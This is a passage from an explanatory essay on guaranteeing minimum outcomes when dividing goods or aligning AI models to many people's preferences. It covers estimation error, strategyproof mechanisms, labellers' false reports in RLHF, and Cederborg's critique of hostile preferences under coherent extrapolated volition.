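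Pooled training sometimes favours the option that a floor would select. Shirali and colleagues describe three equally common types of user who rate short, medium and long summaries.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| First type | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Second type | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Third type | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Pooled training ranks medium summaries first, since they narrowly win their comparisons with 50.3% of the votes. Shirali and colleagues call this promoting mediocrity, because the other two lengths give better outcomes on average. But medium is the only length that gives every type of user more than their worst outcome. The ranking matches the guarantee here by luck, since it also depends on which answers people happened to compare. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, raising a third answer's share of the samples from 2% to 4% reverses the order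 of the other two.

The next table shows which benchmarks a developer can still use when each kind of information is missing.

| Benchmark | Scale unknown | Zero unknown | Choices anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same number of points for everyone | No | No | No |
| No loss compared with a default | Yes | Yes, if people's choices include the default | No |
| A fraction of the best attainable gain | Yes | Yes, if people's choices include the default | No |
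| Maximin share | Yes | Yes, because receiving nothing counts as zero | No |
| A policy's rank among all policies | Yes | Yes | No |
| An equal chance to decide (random dictatorship) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Random dictatorship still works when choices are anonymous, because a system can follow a randomly drawn choice without knowing who made it, as long as everyone contributes equally to every query. The other benchmarks require the developer to know which choices came from the same person.

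### The worst error among many people

Even when the developer knows who made each choice, a promise to everyone fails if a single estimate is too far off. Suppose the errors in people's estimated outcomes are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. Among 2,387 people, the number in the test by Wojtowicz and colleagues, the largest overestimate is expected to be about 3.5s, and among eight billion it is about 6.4s. The formula s√(2 ln n), where n is the number of people, gives upper limits of 3.9s and 6.8s on these expected errors.

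A developer can allow for this by setting a target some margin above the floor. The table shows how many people would still fall below the floor if everyone's estimated outcome were exactly at that target.

| Margin | Share below the floor | Out of 2,387 people | Out of eight billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 1,194 | 4 billion |
| 2s | 2.3% | 54 | 182 million |
| 3.5s | 0.023% | 0.6 | 1.9 million |
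| 6.4s | 0.000000008% | 0 | 0.6 |

Many people will be well above their floor, and the risk is mainly to those whose estimated outcome is right at it. Without a safety margin, about half of those people would actually be below their floor.

The floors that Wojtowicz and colleagues calculate hold for fitted preferences, and some people in their dataset made as few as 20 choices, from which 15 numbers had to be estimated. Even for someone whose preferences depend on a single feature, 20 choices between answers one unit apart leave a standard error of at least 2/√20, or about 0.45, which is large on a scale where a lead of 1 wins 73% of comparisons. To keep the worst error to about 0.5, each of the 2,387 people would have to answer roughly 200 such questions. For eight billion people, each would have to answer only about 650.

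These calculations are probably too optimistic. If the chosen features leave out something many people care about, the errors are not independent, and a whole group can fall below the floor together. Collecting more answers to the same kind of question would not help. A developer who searches for the greatest total will also tend to find models that benefit from the errors, because overestimating how well people would fare under a model makes it look acceptable.

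Protecting a few large groups instead of individuals means fewer estimates can go wrong, but a small group's estimate can still be poor. In the analysis by Mukherjee and colleagues, the limit on a group's error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of its number of labels, so the limit for a group with 100 labels is about ten times as high as for one with 10,000. When they tested MaxMin-RLHF on film reviews, the minority came close to parity with the majority only once it supplied about 20% of the data.

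### What rankings and comparisons can secure

An allocator may be able to avoid estimating numbers by asking people to rank the items, but a ranking does not show how much more someone values one item than another. If two people rank four goods in the same order, each might value them at 4, 1, 1 and 1, for a maximin share of 3, or almost equally at about 1 each, for a share of about 2. A person who gets only the top good may therefore have only about half their share. If that person also gets a second good, the other has at most two lower goods, which may be worth only two thirds of their share. No division based on rankings alone can guarantee both people more than two thirds of their shares, although with full information both could receive their full shares.

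The allocator could learn which case applies by asking the person one more question: do they prefer the top good or the other three together? Divide-and-choose relies entirely on such questions, since the chooser only has to say which of two bundles they prefer.

Lin and colleagues collect the best known results for each kind of information. For goods, the table shows the fraction of a maximin share that an allocator can guarantee, and for chores it shows the largest burden as a multiple of that share.

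| What people provide | Goods | Chores |
|---|---|---|
| A ranking of single items | Of order 1/log n | 5/3 |
| Comparisons between bundles, for any number of people | 1/2 | Just over 13/11 |
| Comparisons between bundles, for very large populations | 1 − ε | 1 + ε |
| Numerical values, for any number of people | 7/9 | 13/11 |

For chores, comparisons do almost as well as complete numbers. For goods, they do as well once the population is large enough, by the theorem that Lin and colleagues proved in November 2026. The number of comparisons they need is of order

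n² log m / ε + n⁸ / ε⁶,

where m is the number of items. Adding items therefore costs little, but adding people is very expensive. For eight billion people, n⁸ is about 1.7 × 10⁷⁹, or 2 × 10⁶⁹ for each person. This is the growth rate of an upper limit, not a count of the questions a better method would need, but it means the theorem does not provide a practical way to question a large population.

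### Mistakes people make about their own preferences

Asking people directly does not remove the problem, because people also make mistakes when they report their preferences. Budish and Kessler (2016), in *Can Market Participants Report their Preferences Accurately (Enough)?*, measured these mistakes in the Course Match trial from the previous section. The 132 Wharton students in the trial had ten minutes to rate 25 courses, and then chose between pairs of complete schedules. The researchers checked whether the students' ratings predicted these choices.

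The ratings matched the student's choice in 84% of 1,661 comparisons, and in 92% of those where the student had a strong preference. When they didn't match, the rejected schedule typically scored about 13% higher than the chosen one. Three quarters of the students made at least one choice that contradicted their ratings.

Students mostly had difficulty reporting how strongly they preferred some courses to others. Contradictions were 21 percentage points more likely when the order of a student's favourite courses was not enough to settle the comparison, for example when one schedule contained their two favourites and three courses they liked much less. A maximin share also depends on strength of preference. Students gave a value above zero to only about half the courses, and most never used the option to say that two courses were worth more or less together than separately. Some preferences,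 such as wanting classes every day from Monday to Thursday, could not be entered on the form.

These mistakes also affected fairness. Based on the students' ratings, only 4 of the 132 envied more of the schedules they were shown under the new method than under the old auction. When they chose between schedules directly, 23 did, while 40 envied more under the auction. The new method was still fairer overall, but much less so than the ratings suggested.

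Direct choices can contain errors too. Of the 115 students who got different schedules from the two methods, 17 changed their answer when Budish and Kessler repeated the question at the end. These students may have been nearly indifferent between the schedules, or they may not have taken much care because nothing depended on their answers. Some of the apparent errors in the ratings could therefore be errors in the comparisons.

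### Margins, further questions and appeals

An allocator dividing goods can build in a safety margin by promising less than the algorithm delivers on the estimates. If the algorithm secures 7/9 of a maximin share but the allocator promises only half, the formula above allows errors of up to about 22% in every value. The margin does not protect a person for whom an item is vital if the allocator has estimated its value to them at zero. Treating a missing answer as unknown, and asking about it, would be safer than treating it as zero.

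For a shared decision, a margin means aiming above the floor. To protect M against errors of 20% in both values, the model would give the more detailed answer 72% of the time instead of 83%. The estimated total would fall from 6 to about 5.3. No margin is possible for two people who want exactly opposite things, since they cannot both be above zero.

The margin should be wider for people the developer knows less about. Mukherjee and colleagues describe a version of this called pessimism, in which the developer uses a cautious estimate from the range that fits the data instead of the single best fit. A method that trains for the worst-off group would then probably focus more on groups with few labels, since their cautious estimates would be lowest. This protects those groups against overconfident estimates, but it could also make other people worse off to help a group that is already doing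 well.

Asking people further questions reduces the uncertainty about their preferences. *Machine Learning-Powered Course Allocation* (Soumalias, Zamanlooy and colleagues, 2022) describes an addition to Course Match that fits a separate model to each student's ratings. It then asks the student to choose between pairs of schedules and updates the model after each answer. It picks questions whose answers are hard for the model to predict. Students' answers matched the model's predictions only 50–60% of the time, compared with over 90% after five questions when the questions were chosen in either of two simpler ways.

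In simulations based on the errors Budish and Kessler measured, ten questions raised students' average utility by 7–11% and the lowest utility by 17–29%. The larger gain at the bottom suggests that reporting mistakes contribute a lot to the worst outcomes, which is encouraging for guaranteeing a minimum. But the lowest utility is not the same as the lowest fraction of a personal benchmark, and the simulated students made the kinds of mistakes the designers programmed.

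A language model could answer the questions on a person's behalf. In *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* by Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues (2025), each student describes what they want once, and a language model uses the description to choose between schedules. The resulting schedules were worth 19.3% more to students than schedules based on their original ratings. The gain was 14.2% when students answered 20 questions themselves. The students were again simulated, and another language model wrote their descriptions from their true values. Every course had unlimited seats, so the test measured how well the system learned preferences, not how it divided scarce places.

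An average gain of this size does not guarantee each student a minimum outcome. In 26% of cases, students did not prefer the new schedule. Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues prove that their training method can tolerate wrong answers as long as the language model is right more than half the time, and every model they tried was right at least 71% of the time. Further answers can outweigh scattered mistakes. But if a student forgets to mention something important, the language model may get every question about it wrong, and that item would again be valued at zero.

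People usually notice when they have received nothing they need, so appeals could catch errors that margins and automated questions miss. Under a maximin share guarantee, someone could appeal by dividing the items into n bundles and reporting that they prefer every bundle to what they received. If that is true, what they received is worth less to them than their maximin share. They don't need to assign numerical values, but the allocator has to trust that they are answering honestly.

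For a shared decision, a developer could show someone pairs of answers, one from the trained model and one from the default, without saying which is which. With 100 pairs, the share in which they choose the trained model's answer has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so a share of 30% would be a serious warning that they are below their floor. It would not be proof, because a few answers that matter greatly to them could outweigh many that matter less.

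There is much less evidence for appeals than for further questions. The 2022 system lets students discard the fitted model and return to their own ratings, but Soumalias, Zamanlooy and colleagues tested it only in simulation and leave open how many real students would use this option. Once an allocator has handed out every item, it can restore one person's share only by taking something back from somebody else, so it would need to hold some items in reserve until appeals close.

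## False reports, threats and hostile preferences

An allocator who has promised everyone a minimum has to do more for a person who appears hard to satisfy. Someone who understands the promise can therefore try to get more by pretending to be harder to satisfy than they are.

### How one lie moves a guarantee

Suppose R and T share four goods, and each spreads 24 points over them. Among the allocations that give both people at least their maximin share, the allocator chooses the one with the highest total points.

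| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 | Good 4 | Maximin share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| R, honest report | 12 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| R, false report | 9 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

If R is honest, R gets good 1, which is worth 12, a full share, and T gets the other three goods. Under the false report, R's share falls to 10 but good 1 is worth only 9, so the allocator has to add a second good. R then holds goods truly worth 16, and the value of T's goods falls from 18 to 12. Without the guarantee, R would get only good 1 under either report. To plan this lie, R needs a fairly good idea of what T will report.

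People have a similar incentive to lie when a floor applies to a shared decision. In the earlier example, L and M share a model whose detail and caution can each be set from −1 to 1. L values detail at 6 and caution at 2, and M values detail at −3. Suppose M really values caution at 4. The developer maximises the total value to both people while keeping each person's value at zero or above.

| M's reported value for caution | Detail | Caution | L's welfare | M's true welfare |
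|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (honest) | 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

If M reports their preferences honestly, they are above the floor and get only ordinary weight. But M can hide how much they like caution so that they appear to need protection from detail, and the floor then makes M count twice.

M could also exaggerate, for example by reporting −7 for detail. If the developer maximised the total without floors, this would push L down to −4, but with floors L stays at 0. Floors therefore reward one kind of lie but limit the damage from another. L's floor depends only on L's own report, so nobody else's lie can push an honest L below it as long as the developer can still meet every floor.

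*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that MaxMin-RLHF, which trains a model for whoever scores lowest, is also vulnerable to false reports. In the paper's example, one labeller values two answers at 0.5 and 0.75, and another values them at 0.5 and 0.375. The method chooses the first answer because it has the higher minimum. If the first labeller claims to get nothing from that answer, the method switches to the second, which raises that labeller's value from 0.5 to 0.75. The paper also gives an example in which a method that maximises total welfare loses almost all of it because a single labeller claims to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody.

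### What honesty costs when people divide goods

A strategyproof procedure removes the temptation, because nobody can gain by misreporting. Amanatidis, Birmpas and Markakis (2016), in *On Truthful Mechanisms for Maximin Share Allocations*, asked how much of a maximin share such a procedure can secure. Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues (2017), in *Truthful Allocation Mechanisms Without Payments*, settled the question for two people with additive valuations, when the procedure hands out every item and uses no lottery. With m items, the best possible fraction is

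1 / ⌊m/2⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. That is a half for four items, 20% for ten and 2% for a hundred. Two honest people could always receive their full shares.

A simple procedure achieves this fraction. One person takes their favourite item, and the other gets everything else. The first person's best division into two bundles has a bundle with at most ⌊m/2⌋ items, so their share is at most ⌊m/2⌋ times the value of their favourite. The second person loses only one item, so they still get at least one whole bundle from their own best division, which is worth at least their full share.

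The proof that nothing does better depends on who controls each item. Suppose both people report that one item is worth more to them than all the others together, and a strategyproof procedure, in which nobody can gain by lying, gives it to the first person. The second person can't get the item by changing their report, because they would then have had a reason to lie in the original case. The first person must also keep getting it under any report that values it above everything else combined, because otherwise they would gain by going back to their original report. Every item therefore has one person who can always claim it.

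If someone could always claim two particular items together, the guarantee would fail. Both people might value those two items highly and the rest at almost nothing. Each person's share would then be worth about one of the two items, but one person would take both and the other would get almost none of that value.

Amanatidis and colleagues prove that, apart from a special case with two items, only one kind of procedure avoids this. It divides the items into two lists, one for each person, though one list may be empty. Each person gets their favourite item from their own list and whatever the other person leaves on the other list. One of the lists has at least half of the m items. If that list has k items, but not all m, its owner might value each of them at 1, the item the other person takes from the other list at k, and everything else at almost nothing. The owner's share is then about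 k, but they get items worth only about 1. If the list has all m items and its owner values them equally, the owner gets one item, while their share is ⌊m/2⌋ items.

None of these procedures uses information about how much more a person values one item than another. The same analysis shows that, for two people and five or more items, no strategyproof procedure of this kind can ensure that neither person prefers the other's bundle once one item is removed from it. Spliddit promised this guarantee, so it could not also have ensured that users never gained by lying.

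Nobody has a complete description of strategyproof procedures for three or more people. Amanatidis and colleagues describe a much larger family of them, so the limit for two people may not apply directly to larger groups.

### What honesty costs in alignment

Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a procedure is strategyproof exactly when it gives each person their favourite outcome from a menu that depends only on other people's reports. Floors fail this test. In the table above, M could get any of the three outcomes by changing what M reported, but M's honest report led to the one M liked least.

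One way to pass the test is to let people vote on each query separately. Each person says which of two answers they prefer, and more votes for an answer never make the model less likely to give it. An honest vote is then best on every query, and nobody can exaggerate because a vote doesn't record how strongly they prefer an answer. In the version called random dictatorship, one voter is drawn at random and the model gives the answer they chose, so an answer's probability equals its share of the votes. This remains strategyproof even if some people are more likely to be drawn than others, as long as their reports don't affect those chances.

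Ignoring the strength of preferences can do great harm. Suppose 99 people would each gain 1 from the first of two answers and one person would lose 1,000. Giving that answer lowers the total by 901, but random dictatorship gives it 99% of the time. The one person's loss could be any size, so the damage has no limit. A procedure that took the person's word for the 1,000 would avoid this, but anybody could then claim to lose 1,000. This makes the people with the most to lose, whom a floor is meant to protect, the hardest to protect with a strategyproof procedure.

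The proof by Wojtowicz and colleagues relies on a less obvious problem: strong preferences can cancel out when added together but still decide how each person votes. Suppose two people both value caution at 1, but one values detail at 10 and the other at −10. The more detailed answer is also the more cautious one in half of the queries, and the less cautious one in the other half. Always giving the cautious answer would be worth 1 to each person. Under random dictatorship, the person drawn chooses every answer by its level of detail, so the model is cautious only half the time and each person's expected value is 0.

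Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that the loss is small when people's preferences lie close to the average. None of their four datasets combined strong, opposite preferences with a weak shared one, and random dictatorship never lost more than 42% of the greatest total. This is reassuring about those populations, but people judging hypothetical kidney patients or trolley problems have little at stake themselves. The results might differ for people whom the decisions could seriously harm.

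Pooled RLHF is close to random dictatorship, but it rewards exaggeration. A labeller who prefers an answer by a score of 1 would honestly choose it about 73% of the time. If they always choose it, and there are ten equally weighted labellers, the model learns to give that answer about 2.7 percentage points more often. The incentive to exaggerate disappears only if everyone already chooses with perfect consistency.

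### A learner based on medians

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove another limit. With k labellers, a strategyproof method can, in the worst case, achieve only 1/k of the greatest total. In their example, each labeller has a different favourite, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to anyone else. They all share a second choice worth just under 1 to each, which gives a total of almost k. By a classic theorem on voting, a strategyproof rule that can select at least three options must follow a single dictator, whose favourite gives a total of about 1.

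They extend the limit to methods that use lotteries, but this step seems less well supported. The theorem they use requires honesty to be in each person's interest however strongly people feel, and their proof checks this for only one pattern of preference strengths. Random dictatorship does reach 1/k of the greatest total whenever no outcome is worth less than zero to anyone.

To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem. They assume that a developer can adjust each feature of the model's behaviour independently, and propose a method with four steps:

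- It estimates how much each labeller values each feature.
- It finds the range of values that fit each labeller's choices.
- It takes the median value of each feature across labellers, for every combination of values in those ranges.
- It picks the policy whose worst result over all these medians is best.

Using the median limits the effect of exaggeration. If five people value a feature at −2, 1, 2, 3 and 50, the median is 2, and it stays 2 if the last person reports 5,000. Some incentive to lie remains, because estimation errors can move a median across zero. The upper bound on what a person can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of labels per person, so quadrupling the labels halves the bound.

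With perfect estimates, the method pushes each feature as far up or down as possible, depending on whether its median is above or below zero. This amounts to a majority vote on each feature, so it also ignores how strongly people feel. Kleine Buening and colleagues state that the result approaches the greatest total as the numbers of labellers and labels grow. Their proof assumes that the median approaches the average, which is true if people's values are spread symmetrically but can be false otherwise. The assumption fails in the earlier example, where 70% mildly prefer something and 30% strongly oppose it, however many people take part.

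The method also needs a lot of data. One part of the limit on lost welfare is proportional to k/√n, where k is the number of labellers and n is the number of labels from each. If the number of labellers doubles, each must provide four times as many labels to keep that part the same.

Cai and colleagues describe other methods that try to reward honesty, including one that gives more weight to labellers who prove more accurate. Weighting by accuracy makes sense when there is a correct answer, but not when people want different things.

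### Someone who wants everyone else to suffer

So far, people have lied about what they want for themselves. A different problem arises when someone honestly wants others to be worse off.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for an extremely advanced AI. The AI would do what existing people would want if they knew what it knew, thought as fast as it did, and understood themselves better, to the extent that most of them would agree. In a later version, a delegate bargains for each person on the assumption that a random draw will settle the vote, so the default is a random dictator.

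In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg imagines that one of the people the AI serves, Bill, believes everybody else deserves to suffer. Suppose there are 1,000 people and ordinary disagreements affect each of them by at most 100 points. If each of the others would lose a million points under Bill's chosen punishment, a one-in-1,000 chance of it gives them an average loss of 1,000 points each. They would rather accept the worst ordinary outcome than risk the draw, so Bill can demand almost anything. If they would lose only 1,000 points under the punishment, the average loss would be 1 point, and Bill could demand very little. Bill's power therefore grows with the amount of harm Bill wants to do. The others might even have to accept some milder suffering as part of a deal with Bill.

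If one person in a thousand wanted the same punishment, that group would have as much influence as Bill does here, even though a single Bill among eight billion people would have only a tiny chance of being drawn. A powerful AI could also inflict harm far greater than a million points. Yudkowsky has since described this flaw on the proposal's page.

Cederborg assumes that the AI knows everyone's wishes perfectly, so Bill isn't bluffing. If the AI relied on reports, people with no wish to hurt anyone would have a reason to claim one as a negotiating tactic.

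A guaranteed minimum can make hostile preferences more harmful if it counts wishes about other people. Suppose Bill gives a score of 0 to a world in which everyone else thrives and 100 to one in which they all suffer as much as possible. If the default is the first world, guaranteeing Bill 10% of his best attainable gain means guaranteeing that other people will suffer.

### Three repairs

**One response is to allow only changes that harm nobody.** Delegates would still bargain, and the default would still be a random dictator, but they could vote only for actions that leave nobody worse off. Bill could then no longer threaten anyone. As explained earlier, Cederborg objects that no action would qualify. A defender might compare each action with a world without powerful AI, so that at least one option harms nobody. But suppose one person thinks an AI that leaves heretics unpunished is worse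 than no AI. Punishing heretics would harm them, and that person could block everything else, so the AI may have nothing useful left to do.

Removing the random default would end Bill's threat, which depends on the chance of being drawn. A small hostile group would then have no special power, but a united majority of 51% could again do what it likes to everyone else. The developer would still have to decide what happens if bargaining fails, and any fixed outcome chosen instead would favour whoever likes it best.

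Cederborg thinks an AI is safe for an individual only if that person has a meaningful say in the AI's aims for them. A clever AI that aimed to hurt someone would find a way around most other restrictions. If everyone had that say, the AI would not adopt Bill's wish that others suffer if those people objected.

Cederborg offers this as a necessary condition for safety, not a complete design. If "influence" means a veto, shared decisions can deadlock as they can under the first repair, but if it means less, a majority might still override it. It's also unclear which wishes concern another person, and Cederborg accepts that this will be so in some cases. A wish for a quiet street, for example, is about both one's own life and what the neighbours may do.

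A reader of the essay objected that developers are more likely to build AI that follows instructions than AI that serves everyone's values at once. Cederborg replied that people could later use an instruction-following AI to build the other kind, so the problem would remain.

### Whether ignoring hostile wishes is neutral

A developer could build the third repair into a guarantee by basing each person's floor only on what happens to that person. Bill would then be entitled to good treatment but not to anyone's suffering. This rule is impartial in one sense, because it applies to everyone and avoids the need to judge whose wishes are malicious, unlike Harsanyi's proposal to leave malice out of the sum.

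However, the rule favors some moral views over others. The floor gives no weight to a sincere belief that justice requires punishment, even when that belief matters more to the person than their own comfort. It also gives no weight to kind wishes, so a parent who cares mainly about a child's safety has no claim to that safety, although the child has a separate one. In Cederborg's knuckle-cracking example, the rule favors Dave over everyone else.

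Cederborg answers that there is no neutral result for the rule to distort. People disagree even about how to settle disagreements, so a group has no single will until somebody chooses a way to combine its members' wishes. Every way of combining them favours someone, and the random default favours whoever wants to do the most harm. This seems right, but it only shows that counting hostile wishes is no more neutral than ignoring them. It does not show which choice is better.

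A compromise is to ignore wishes about other people when setting the floors, but count them when choosing among the options that meet every floor. The parent's concern for the child and the wish for punishment would both still affect the result. How well a person is protected would depend on how high their floor is, because a billion people who each mildly wanted to hurt that person could still push them down to it.
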